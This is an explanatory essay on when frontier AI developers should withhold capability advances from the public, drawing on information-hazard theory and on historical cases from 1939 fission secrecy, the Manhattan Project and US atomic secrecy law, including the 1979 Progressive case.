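# When frontier AI developers should keep capability advances secret from the public

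## What an AI developer can keep secret, and from whom

In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and its rival OpenAI reported that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in part of the cryptography that internet traffic depends on, while testing unreleased AI models. The companies had told the US government but would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

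Both are frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. They held back part of a capability advance, which is something an AI model can do, or a result it has produced, that was not possible before. The question of whether to keep such things from the public is older than AI. Nuclear physicists argued about it in 1939, academic cryptographers fought the US National Security Agency over it in the 1970s, and virologists faced it in 2011 with two papers on bird flu. With AI, the people deciding mostly work for private companies that also sell the technology.

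AI researchers have traditionally published their work. In 2017, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, described the leading developers as highly, though not maximally, open. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. In 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with little detail about how it had built it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) reports that by 2026 developers were increasingly using very capable models internally, for engineering and AI research, with limited outside oversight.

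### Five things to withhold

A developer can disclose some facts about a capability advance and hide others, though arguments about secrecy often treat it as a single choice. Bostrom's 2017 paper describes several dimensions of openness, each a matter of degree. A developer can hide that an advance exists, or admit it and hide how large it is. It can also hide the method, the model itself, or the date of the advance.

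Much of the later argument depends on two of these. Existence disclosure means telling people that a result or capability exists, without saying how the developer achieved it. Method disclosure means publishing enough detail for others to reproduce the result.

A developer can announce an advance without revealing how large it is. After the cryptography statement, nobody outside knew whether the weaknesses only undercut some assumptions behind the affected standards or broke the standards completely. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that people online speculated, with some fearing that banks were days or weeks from exposure.

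A company can keep the model and the method secret separately. It can publish a paper and keep the model, or release the model without revealing how it was trained. The date of a discovery lets a rival judge how far behind it is, and lets citizens work out how long the company and the officials it told kept the finding to themselves. Without that date, outsiders can't measure the secrecy window, which is the time between a discovery and the moment others have it through rediscovery, leak or publication.

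*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides the choices into what to release, when, and to whom. Their companion paper, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), lists the options. A developer can release anything from a fully working system, through source code and training data, to a bare concept. It can fix a release date in advance, reassess the risk every couple of months, release weaker versions before stronger ones, or wait for an outside event, such as another group replicating the work.

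A developer can disclose some facts about a capability while withholding others. Suppose its unreleased model learns to predict, from a photograph of a vine leaf, the week in which the grapes will ripen. The company announces this at a trade fair and publishes the model's error, two days either way across forty vineyards. It keeps the training method secret, lets one growers' cooperative use the model, and never says when the model first gained the ability. A wine merchant can plan around the news, and a competitor learns that such predictions are possible but cannot copy the system. The company could instead have published the whole method in a specialist journal without mentioning how well it worked, so experts would have had no reason to look at it.

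Hiding that something exists differs from hiding its details. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) calls a government secret shallow when outsiders know that officials are withholding something and deep when they have no idea there is anything to ask about. He takes the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. In her account, an employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her can decide whether to find out what happened there, but one who never hears of the meeting has no such choice, however vigilant she is. Pozen turns this into a scale based on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they learn it.

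Pozen also points out that hardly any secret is deep if it is described generally enough, and this difficulty applies to AI companies too. Everybody knows that the large developers have unreleased models, so a developer could say that it has no deep secrets. Pozen has no complete answer, but he relies on notice, meaning whether people could have anticipated the particular secret from what they already knew. By that standard, knowing that unreleased models exist gives people rather little notice that one of them has found flaws in internet cryptography.

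### The audiences

A developer that informs the public also informs its rivals and foreign intelligence services. So a company worried about only one competitor may end up telling no one, even though it could inform government, vetted experts and its own staff privately, at least for a while.

But the effect of telling the government a secret depends on which officials learn it. Pozen imagines a Central Intelligence Agency plot to assassinate a foreign leader, known only to the agency's leadership and a few people in the White House. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers would barely change the number of people who know, but it would probably change the outcome, because the lawyers' main job is to enforce the law, which forbids assassination. Something similar should hold when an AI company reports an advance, because officials at an intelligence agency and officials at a safety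 regulator would look for different things in the same document and have different powers to act on it.

Developers can share some information with vetted experts without making it public. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish high-level summaries about the models they use internally and give the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties, such as the independent evaluator METR. For some facts, they suggest delaying publication instead. For example, a developer could tell auditors immediately whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, and tell everyone else a little later.

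A developer can also keep secrets from its own staff, the audience that outsiders most easily forget. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. It predicts that only leadership, security and a few teams inside an internal silo would know what the newest systems could do. Compartmentalization of this kind, in which workers get only the information their own tasks require, makes leaks less likely. But it also excludes from the discussion many of the people who would best understand the danger if they heard of it.

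### Information hazards

The usual term for the danger of sharing information is "information hazard", from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm directly or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom lists a few dozen kinds, of which three matter most for capability advances.

A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea or piece of data that is already public. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do damage, and anyone who points out the promising ones shortens that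 search.

Disclosing a method carries the data hazard, but disclosing only that an advance exists also carries risk. Bostrom notes that demonstrating that something is possible can make it more likely that another party will try to replicate it and succeed. Visible concealment doesn't solve this, because an adversary who notices that someone is trying to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable and invest more in it. When a company announces a finding but says the details are too dangerous to publish, a capable reader learns that the search is worth pursuing. How much that hint helps depends on how hard the remaining work is, which varies greatly between fields.

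Bostrom does not try to estimate how common or serious the harms in his catalogue are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it. Showing that a result is hazardous in his sense is therefore far from enough to show that a developer should hide it.

### The case for withholding and the case against

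The main argument for withholding a method is that its author can't control who uses it once it is public. Defenders also need time to prepare, and computer security has long had ways of giving it to them. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) describe the worry that under full disclosure, where the finder of a flaw immediately tells everyone everything, attackers may exploit the flaw before anyone has a fix. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and tells the public later, on an agreed schedule. The other argument for withholding concerns rivals and is partly about safety. Bostrom (2017) argues that openness about science and source code brings competitors closer together, which leaves the leader less room to pause or to accept a weaker system in exchange for better controls. Charnock and colleagues see a smaller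 version of the same effect. If a developer revealed that it had shifted much of its computing power to internal use, others might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research.

But secrecy reduces oversight. Openness lets outsiders see some of what happens inside laboratories, which *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) treats as necessary for holding them accountable. Bostrom adds that insiders are poor judges of their own safety because a developer gets plenty of objective feedback about what its system can do and much less about whether it is safe, which leaves more room for self-deception about safety. Secrecy also weakens the incentive to fix flaws. Hall and colleagues point out that hiding a flawed system leaves the flaw in place for someone else to find, whereas publication pushes the designers to repair it and teaches other designers what to avoid.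 Secrecy can also undermine legitimacy. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that restricted publication could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. People who live with the consequences of a decision also have some claim to know that somebody made it, and a deep secret keeps them from knowing.

Much of the disagreement is about whether secrecy works. If another sufficiently motivated group will reach the same result anyway (independent rediscovery), secrecy only delays it, perhaps by months. Whittlestone and Ovadya identify this as one of the beliefs that divide the two camps, and they observe that a delay can still be worthwhile when defenders use it. The AI Futures Project essay explains that its author once opposed openness about AGI for fear of an intense race, but now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whether or not anyone announces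 anything. On that view, secrecy reduces oversight without slowing the race. The essay proposes a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and can criticise the people in charge, while the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) stay closed.

### Three motives that look alike

A developer may keep a secret for safety, national security or commercial advantage. Bostrom's 2011 typology helps to separate these motives by who would gain from the information. The safety motive applies to what he calls a development hazard, where a technology would lend itself to abuse by many kinds of people, groups and states. National security is concerned with enemy hazards, where the information would strengthen a particular enemy. The commercial motive applies to competitiveness hazards, where the information would help another firm gain on the developer, and the loss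 of intellectual property is a special case. Bostrom concedes that the boundaries are vague and that one technology can pose several of these risks at once. For example, a method for finding flaws in cryptography would be useful to a thief, a foreign intelligence service and a competing laboratory.

Secrecy looks the same from outside whatever the developer's motive, and the evidence that would reveal the motive tends to be secret too. Occasionally an insider is frank about it. When OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was "simply a competitive environment", in which the company did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason later, as models grew more capable. That may well have been an honest forecast, but if the reason changed while the policy stayed the same,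 outsiders could not tell when it happened.

A company can also have both commercial and safety motives for the same action. In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* described the two companies warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that keep their models closed stand to benefit if officials scrutinize open ones more closely. The warning could still be true, but on its own it is weak evidence of the companies' motive.

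Some reasons for secrecy fit none of the three headings, and no company is likely to volunteer them. The AI Futures Project essay mentions fear of a public backlash and, privately, fear that someone might shut the project down. Embarrassment is another reason. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may not want to publish the results of stress tests on its own safeguards. Those results could show attackers where the weaknesses are, and could also show everyone that the safeguards are bad. A company that withholds them on security grounds is citing a real risk, but it is also sparing itself embarrassment.

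The *Report prepared by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) on Publication Norms* (2020) warns that people with a financial or social stake in a model could use "alternative release strategies" as a loophole to suppress inconvenient findings without being held accountable for censorship. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) likewise warns that an exception for information hazards can become a cover for selective secrecy unless the rules specify who decides, by what criteria, and how they are held accountable.

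People who benefit from secrecy may sincerely believe it is needed. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that access to classified information is the chief source of power for many insiders, and who was not surprised that they see publication as a danger to national security. Outsiders cannot verify a company's motive, but they can compare the motive it states with the information it withholds. Fear of misuse easily explains why a company would hide a method but is a weaker explanation for hiding a date, though a foreign laboratory might learn from a date how fast such work goes.

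## Fission research and the Manhattan Project, 1939–1945

In January 1939 physicists in many countries learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process they called fission. Chemists in Berlin had discovered it a few weeks earlier. If fission also released neutrons, those could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Only two groups were then testing whether fission released neutrons. Frédéric Joliot led one in Paris. The other, at Columbia University in New York, included Enrico Fermi, who had just fled Fascist Italy.

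### Szilard's appeal

Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee physicist, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. According to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which draws on the participants' papers and interviews, Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only among themselves. British colleagues thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and his secrecy was foreign to science. They had some reason to doubt him. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), that the patent relied on a nuclear process nobody had yet observed, and that Szilard in those years looked like "kind of a crank".

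The discovery of fission supplied the process missing from Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction. He suggested to Fermi that they keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, but to Fermi that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that he might cable later if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot on other business and mentioned that he was working on fission too, but said nothing about secrecy. No cable came, and Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

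The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Authors would still submit papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, as did John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

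Joliot refused. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of 1945, attributes his refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, sent before all the Americans had joined the scheme. Weart, who had access to Joliot's papers, gives a fuller explanation. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His group also doubted that everybody would keep to the pact, which as far as they knew was the idea of two refugees loosely attached to the Columbia laboratory. They needed the credit for their results to raise money for work on nuclear power, and a muddled American press release had led them to think that the main result was already public. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them.

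On 22 April Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. According to Weart, the paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to write to their governments, which led to official research programmes. He calls the failure of Szilard's effort disastrous. Publication did speed up the German work, but it also prompted the physicist George Thomson to approach the British government. In Wellerstein's account, a British committee's report two years later convinced American science administrators that a bomb was practical. The paper therefore helped to start the Allied programme as well as the German one.

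### Breit's committee

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but American journals continued to publish on it. *The Academy in World War II*, the National Academies' history of the US National Academy of Sciences, counts almost a hundred papers on fission worldwide by early October 1939. Szilard asked the new federal committee on uranium to act, and suggested paying young physicists extra to make up for the reputation they would lose by not publishing. At the committee's meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

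Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own long paper on reactors, and had persuaded Herbert Anderson, a Columbia graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was in proof. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. Turner agreed to delay the paper but told Szilard that it was "a little difficult to figure out the guiding principle" when newspapers were writing freely about uranium.

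Then on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley, who had produced neptunium, the first step on the path that Turner had predicted. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. McMillan and Abelson had not seen that their work on new elements had anything to do with fission, so even if they were willing to withhold sensitive results, they had no reason to withhold this one. Someone with a wider view of the field would have had to read the letter before publication to stop it.

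Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had talked at length with Szilard, and that spring he proposed a committee under the National Research Council to carry out prepublication review, in which an outside body reads papers before they appear and may ask for changes or suppression. The Smyth Report describes the procedure. An editor who doubted whether to print a paper sent it to Breit, either directly or through the chairman of the parent committee, the mathematician Luther Eisenhart. Breit usually mailed it to the other members of his uranium subcommittee, who included Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner, and then told the editor their decision. The subcommittee cleared harmless papers for publication and sent sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement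 of the authors' public spirit.

The parent committee covered every field of possible military interest, and within a year 237 journals were cooperating, though no law required them to. Neither Weart nor the Smyth Report gives a total for the papers Breit's group read or stopped. The nearest figure comes from correspondence described in *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024). In March 1946 Tate listed 18 articles and letters on nuclear physics whose authors had voluntarily withheld them during the war. Two of them reported the discovery of plutonium. Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and their colleagues had submitted these in January and March 1941, and they appeared in April 1946. Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951, so the delay does not seem to have deprived them of credit.

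The number of referrals soon fell to almost nothing, mostly because physicists had gone into war work and stopped writing journal papers. The arrangement also had unusual advantages. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office, the leading researchers knew one another, and France was collapsing as the committee formed. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

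Even under a voluntary system, someone had to decide whom to trust. Breit recalled in a telephone interview (Weart, *Gregory Breit*, 1975) that he named his subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He said he left Szilard off his list because some people were prejudiced against him, and had great trouble over the physicist Hans Bethe, whom someone in a high position thought unreliable. Bethe later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

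Wellerstein told Grace that control of the secrecy system passed from individuals to journals, then to civilian government bodies, and finally to the army. The people who built the system expected it to be temporary, and even the military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war.

### Graphite and the German project

Historians argue most about one withheld result, a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite could serve as a moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had let the group publish in 1939, changed his mind and asked Fermi to keep the figure secret.

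In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured the diffusion length of neutrons in graphite as about 35 centimetres, when the correct value was about 50. He concluded that carbon was hardly suitable, and the German project turned to heavy water, which it never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thought that publishing the Columbia figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of the wartime reactor programmes, also attributes the German decision to Bothe's result.

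Others doubt that Bothe made a measurement error at all. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes Rudolf Peierls, a physicist on the British and American projects, who held that Bothe measured correctly but that his "pure" graphite contained impurities too slight for chemists to detect. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, tested this by recalculating the experiment with modern data, which lowered Bothe's absorption figure for his graphite from 9.2 to 7.7 millibarns (a unit for how readily nuclei absorb neutrons). They then simulated graphite with the impurities that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had found in the same product a few months after Bothe's experiment, and got almost exactly the same number. The graphite really did absorb neutrons that readily. It contained more boron, a strong absorber,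 than any graphite that Fermi's group considered.

Park and colleagues conclude that the Americans succeeded largely because they had an exceptionally pure raw material, and that the Germans rejected graphite for sensible reasons. They dispute the popular account that one botched experiment kept Germany from building the bomb. They quote Richard Rhodes, who wrote the best-known history of the bomb, among those who suspect that the graphite measurement diverted the German programme.

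Their account weakens the case for secrecy but does not refute it. Werner Heisenberg had predicted in 1939 that carbon would absorb few neutrons, and Bothe's result appeared to refute him. A published American figure would have supported Heisenberg and suggested that Bothe's sample was at fault. But Hanle soon found the boron, so the German project already had the missing information, although Bothe apparently never heard about it directly. German industry had also lost its imports of American petroleum coke, from which it made its best graphite, in January 1940. On this evidence, publication would have given the Germans a useful hint, but they might not have had the materials to act on it.

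### What Flyorov noticed

In the usual Russian account, which Scientific Russia retells in *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the physicist Georgy Flyorov was serving as a lieutenant in 1942 when he noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded from their absence that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one.

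Flyorov had a personal reason to look, having helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. The science bookseller Ptak quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's scientific director, as saying that the lack of any American response to that discovery helped convince the Soviets. Bostrom describes this danger of visible concealment, in which a rival notices that an idea is being hidden and infers that it is valuable.

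Soviet officials had other ways to learn of the possibility, though. In February 1941, a year before Flyorov's letter, the *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* proposed military work on atomic energy and cited recent research papers, most of them published abroad. Soviet agents in London were also reporting on the British project from the autumn of 1941. According to Scientific Russia, the army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed that the Western work existed.

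The press also reported the silence. A brief item in Time said that the National Academy had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications. In 1942 the magazine's *Science: Hush-Hushed* called the shortage of scientific news the biggest scientific news of the year. It also reported that nearly three in four physicists were on military work. Most of them were building things like radar, which could explain the thin journals without a bomb project. Flyorov could draw a more specific inference because he knew which papers should have appeared. His letter probably strengthened a case that already rested on spies' reports and published papers.

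### Compartments

The US Army took over the bomb programme in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge of what became the Manhattan Project. Unlike Breit, Groves had to keep a secret among a workforce that reached about 130,000 people at its peak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. He relied on compartmentalization, the rule that each person should know only what the job required. In his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, he argued that the rule helped efficiency as well as security, because it kept people focused on their own work rather than everybody else's.

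Many of the scientists thought compartmentalization was based on a mistaken view of how research gets done. Szilard, who worked at the project's Chicago laboratory, told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by keeping related facts apart. He was hardly a neutral witness, since he and Groves detested each other, and nobody can know how fast the project would have gone without the rule. Edward Condon, an associate director at Los Alamos, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks, largely over security policy.

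J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, obtained an exception and held a regular colloquium where scientific staff could hear about problems outside their own groups, which Groves reluctantly tolerated. The army kept the laboratory on a remote, guarded site and censored its mail. Because the strictest controls were on contact with outsiders, the scientists could talk fairly freely among themselves. Even so, many of them thought the secrecy violated scientific ideals, as Harris (2021) notes in *How nuclear information has been hidden*, a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy.

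Security rules kept staff at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee from learning the physics they needed to work safely, according to *Los Alamos from Below*, a lecture by Richard Feynman, who was a young physicist at Los Alamos during the war. The plant was separating the kind of uranium that the bomb needed. Emilio Segrè went there from Los Alamos to check on the work and saw staff handling and storing the material without knowing that too much of it in one place could set off a chain reaction. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff learned how the danger arose. The officer in charge agreed after a few minutes' thought, and the engineers redesigned the plant's procedures.

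Feynman also describes a group of technically trained young soldiers whom the army assigned to run calculating machines at Los Alamos without telling them what the numbers were for. They completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose, they completed nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. They had also improved their methods, partly on their own initiative, so the explanation doesn't account for the whole gain. Groves expected ignorance to keep people at their work, but in this group it had the opposite effect.

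### Congress, Truman and the scientists' petitions

Very few elected officials knew about the project they were funding. An interviewee in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* says that seven or eight members of Congress knew, and describes how the leadership passed $800 million in secret. The whole project cost about $2 billion. House Speaker Sam Rayburn once saw one of the informed congressmen talking to a reporter, guessed from the congressman's face what he had revealed, and told the reporter that a good American would not write about it.

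In 1943 a Senate committee nearly uncovered the project through ordinary oversight. The committee, chaired by Harry Truman, was investigating waste and profiteering in war production, and its inquiries reached a plant that was being built near Pasco, Washington, to make plutonium. On 17 June the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, telephoned Truman and asked him to leave the plant alone, and Truman did. The committee's job was to question such spending, but it had only Stimson's word that the money was well spent.

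In 1941 President Roosevelt limited discussion of general atomic policy to six people, including Vice President Henry Wallace. When Truman became vice president in 1945, Roosevelt did not tell him about the bomb project. *President Truman is briefed on Manhattan Project* (2009) recounts that Truman learned the full details on 25 April, almost two weeks after Roosevelt's death made him president. He had little more than three months before Hiroshima to think about a weapon that others had been planning for years.

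Scientists who objected could appeal only to officials who already shared the secret. In June 1945 a group at the Chicago laboratory under James Franck warned in a report that the bomb could not remain an American "secret weapon" for more than a few years (quoted in Esposito, 2008, *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy*). In July Szilard, who had begun the secrecy campaign, organised a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. *Neutrino Physics in Historical Context* (2019) gives a hundred signatures, though the usual count for the final version is seventy. The petition went through army channels, and Truman never saw it. Szilard had no lawful way to take his argument to the public.

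### Spies and the Smyth Report

The Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British mission and worked in the Theoretical Division. In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test, he confessed that he had passed details of the bomb to Soviet intelligence (*John Ward*, 2020). Theodore Hall, whom Los Alamos had hired at eighteen, also gave information to the Soviets. The American public learned of his role only in the 1990s, when the government released decoded Soviet cables.

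Both men worked at the site with the freest discussion, but this does not fully vindicate Groves, because Fuchs learned much of what he passed on through his own assigned work. He would still have had that information under a strict need-to-know rule. Compartments limit what one disloyal person can reveal, but they do little when that person's job is at the centre of the project.

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 ended the secrecy about the bomb's existence. Six days later the government released the Smyth Report, in which the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth explained the general science and the project's history. Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens could not fulfill their responsibility for national policy unless they were informed. But in the foreword, Groves told readers not to seek further information and warned that anyone who disclosed more without authorization faced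 penalties under the Espionage Act.

Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime science, drew much the same boundary when he wrote to Truman that September. He argued that the secret lay mainly in how the bombs were constructed and manufactured, and that the government could not keep scientific knowledge from Russia without also keeping it from most American scientists. He feared a secret arms race more than sharing the science.

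Editors soon used the Smyth Report to judge what they could publish. When Tate prepared to print the 18 withheld papers in 1946, he judged that the report had already indicated everything in the letters among them. Condon, by then president of the American Physical Society, agreed that more delay would only harm research, but he wanted Tate to check because of what he called "spy scare hysteria". Richard Tolman, who had led the project's declassification committee, replied that such a paper belonged to its author and that the editor had no legal duty to consult anyone, although a prudent editor would. Many of the papers appeared that April. On 1 August, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put such decisions under federal law.

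## American atomic secrecy law after 1945

Congress started with a looser bill, Senator Brien McMahon's draft of December 1945, which would have left basic nuclear research free and restricted only "related technical information". Quist's *Security Classification of Information* recounts that legislators found this line hard to draw. Early in 1946 news broke of Soviet atomic spying in North America, and they settled on controlling nearly all nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act moved the bomb programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and created a legal category called restricted data. This category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fissions in them, and using that material to generate power. Wellerstein told D’Agostino (2021) that probably about three people wrote and proofread the clause.

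### Born secret

Ordinary government information becomes secret only when an authorized official decides that it meets criteria set by presidential executive order. A fact that falls within the definition of restricted data is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, without any official decision, which is why officials call such information "born classified" or "born secret". The AEC could remove information from the category but never needed to add any.

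The doctrine also covers people with no connection to the government. The National Academies noted in a review of classification at the Department of Energy that the department reads the law as applying even without government involvement. Quist explains that a private person may lawfully work out restricted data but may not pass it to anyone who lacks authorization. She might even lose the right to keep her own work if she has no security clearance.

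The rule for non-atomic secrets was almost the reverse. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations quoted an order by President Carter that barred officials from classifying private research unless it drew on secrets the researcher had received or the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The order did not affect a separate law that let defence agencies impose secrecy on patent applications.

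For three decades the AEC and its successors enforced the doctrine on private parties mostly by asking them to comply. In March 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb, which Truman had just decided to develop. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their research on enriching uranium with centrifuges, and they did.

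Congress relaxed the law in 1954 so that industry could build power reactors and the United States could share reactor technology abroad. It barely changed the definition of restricted data but made the data easier to release. The old act let the AEC release only what would not harm "the common defense and security", while the new one let it release anything that could be published without "undue risk". The commission also had to keep reviewing what it could release.

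### The *Progressive* case

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to investigate the secrecy around nuclear weapons. Morland had never held a security clearance and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He spent six months reading public sources, visiting weapons plants and interviewing staff with official permission, then wrote an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors argued that citizens needed such information to form opinions about nuclear weapons, and that the government's secrecy gave them a false sense of security.

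In February 1979 the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the article to the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's powers over restricted data, and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued. In March Judge Robert Warren, in Milwaukee, issued a preliminary injunction, an order forbidding publication until a court had decided the case. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren wrote that he knew of no earlier American order of this kind.

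Warren relied on affidavits and did not have the experts cross-examined. The secretaries of state and defense swore that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread. Bethe swore that the article's design concepts were not in the public literature, and that he did not believe scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them. On the magazine's side, Theodore Postol of Argonne National Laboratory swore that any competent physicist could derive the information from an encyclopedia article. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory, also disputed the government's technical claims. The magazine's lawyers got clearances to read the secret affidavits but could not discuss them with their clients. Morland and the editors had refused clearances, which would have required them to keep silent, so they never saw the full case against them.

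Warren concluded that some of the article's concepts were not public. He also held that assembling public facts adds something to them, because recognizing which ones matter takes skill. He did not think that just anybody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, since that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work, and he pointed out that only five countries had the weapon some 26 years after the first American success. He saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate policy.

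The magazine cited the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers print a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren answered that those papers were historical, that the government had shown little harm from their publication beyond embarrassment, and that no statute like the Atomic Energy Act had applied.

A "disparity of risk" decided the matter for Warren. If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would seriously damage press freedom, but someone could correct the error later. If he wrongly let it publish, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This is a good argument when the chance of disaster is appreciable, but Warren never estimated that chance. Without an estimate, the same reasoning would justify suppressing almost anything an official could connect to nuclear war.

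Meanwhile, the information was coming out elsewhere. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government had declassified them by mistake, and Warren ruled in June that the mistake did not make them public. Scientists at Argonne complained to a Senate subcommittee that the government's affidavits had confirmed that Morland was substantially right, something nobody could have known from open sources. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it. Then in September the *Madison Press Connection* published a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby. Hansen had worked out his own design without seeing Morland's article.

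The government abandoned the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed it on 1 October. *The Progressive* published the article in November. The injunction had blocked publication for about six months, but the lawsuit had shown foreign weapon designers that an amateur's account was worth taking seriously.

### What the case left undecided

One trial judge accepted that the government could stop a magazine from printing what its writer had worked out without access to classified documents. He held that the law was neither too vague nor too broad, and that he could have issued the order even without that law. No higher court ruled on these questions, so it remains unsettled whether Congress can constitutionally make a private person's own deductions secret, and how much of an idea must already be public before the government can no longer keep the rest secret.

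Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, considers Warren's opinion a continuing precedent. Judges can cite it, but a district judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts. Quist knows of no other lawsuit over restricted data against a private party that refused to comply.

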